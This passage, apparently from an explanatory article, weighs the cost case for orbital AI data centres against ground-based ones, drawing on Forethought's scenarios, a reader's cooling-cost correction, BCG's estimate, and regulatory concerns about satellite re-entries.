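The predicted dates vary most. Musk said in early 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought expects no meaningful share of AI computing to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks much of the new capacity built in the following decade could be. In its slow scenario, 4 gigawatts reach orbit in 2031, while forecasts for new capacity on the ground are around 100 gigawatts by 2030. Its fast scenario has about 10,000 Starship launches by 2028. The same forum reader pointed out that this would be some 50 times SpaceX's current rate.

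### From possible to worth planning for

A physicist told The Intercept (2026) that with enough money "you could absolutely put GPUs in space", but an investor also needs to know how much that would save. The computing hardware costs the same in orbit as on Earth. By Forethought's figures, even if launches, satellites and power were free, the orbital total would be $25.6 billion, 30% less than the cheapest Earth total of $36.8 billion. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, the saving is $1.8 billion, or 5%.

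One wrong input could eliminate a margin that small. The reader who corrected the radiator formula also thought Forethought had overestimated the cost of cooling on Earth, using $2.5 to $3 billion per gigawatt when the figure should be about $0.7 billion. This correction would remove between a quarter of the saving and all of it, depending on how much of the cooling cost falls within the five years. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground, and thinks they are unlikely to become cheaper.

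Speed may be a better reason to build in orbit than cost. If chips lose their value evenly over five years, a gigawatt's worth of chips loses about $5 billion by sitting idle for a year, nearly three times the $1.8 billion saving. A company facing a long wait for electricity might therefore accept a more expensive site that was ready sooner. At present, this favours building on the ground with gas turbines and batteries, which companies can already buy.

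How much evidence someone needs depends on the decision. A company choosing where to install chips in 2028 can reasonably ignore orbit. SpaceX can justify a few test satellites even if the full constellation is unlikely to be profitable, because they would measure the failure rates and radiator weights that analysts now have to assume. Regulators have reason to act before the economics are clear. If each satellite lasts five years, replacing a million of them means about 550 falling back into the atmosphere every day. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports concerns about these re-entries, collisions and damage to astronomy. Other people would bear much of the harm, so the project could be a bad idea even if it is profitable for SpaceX.
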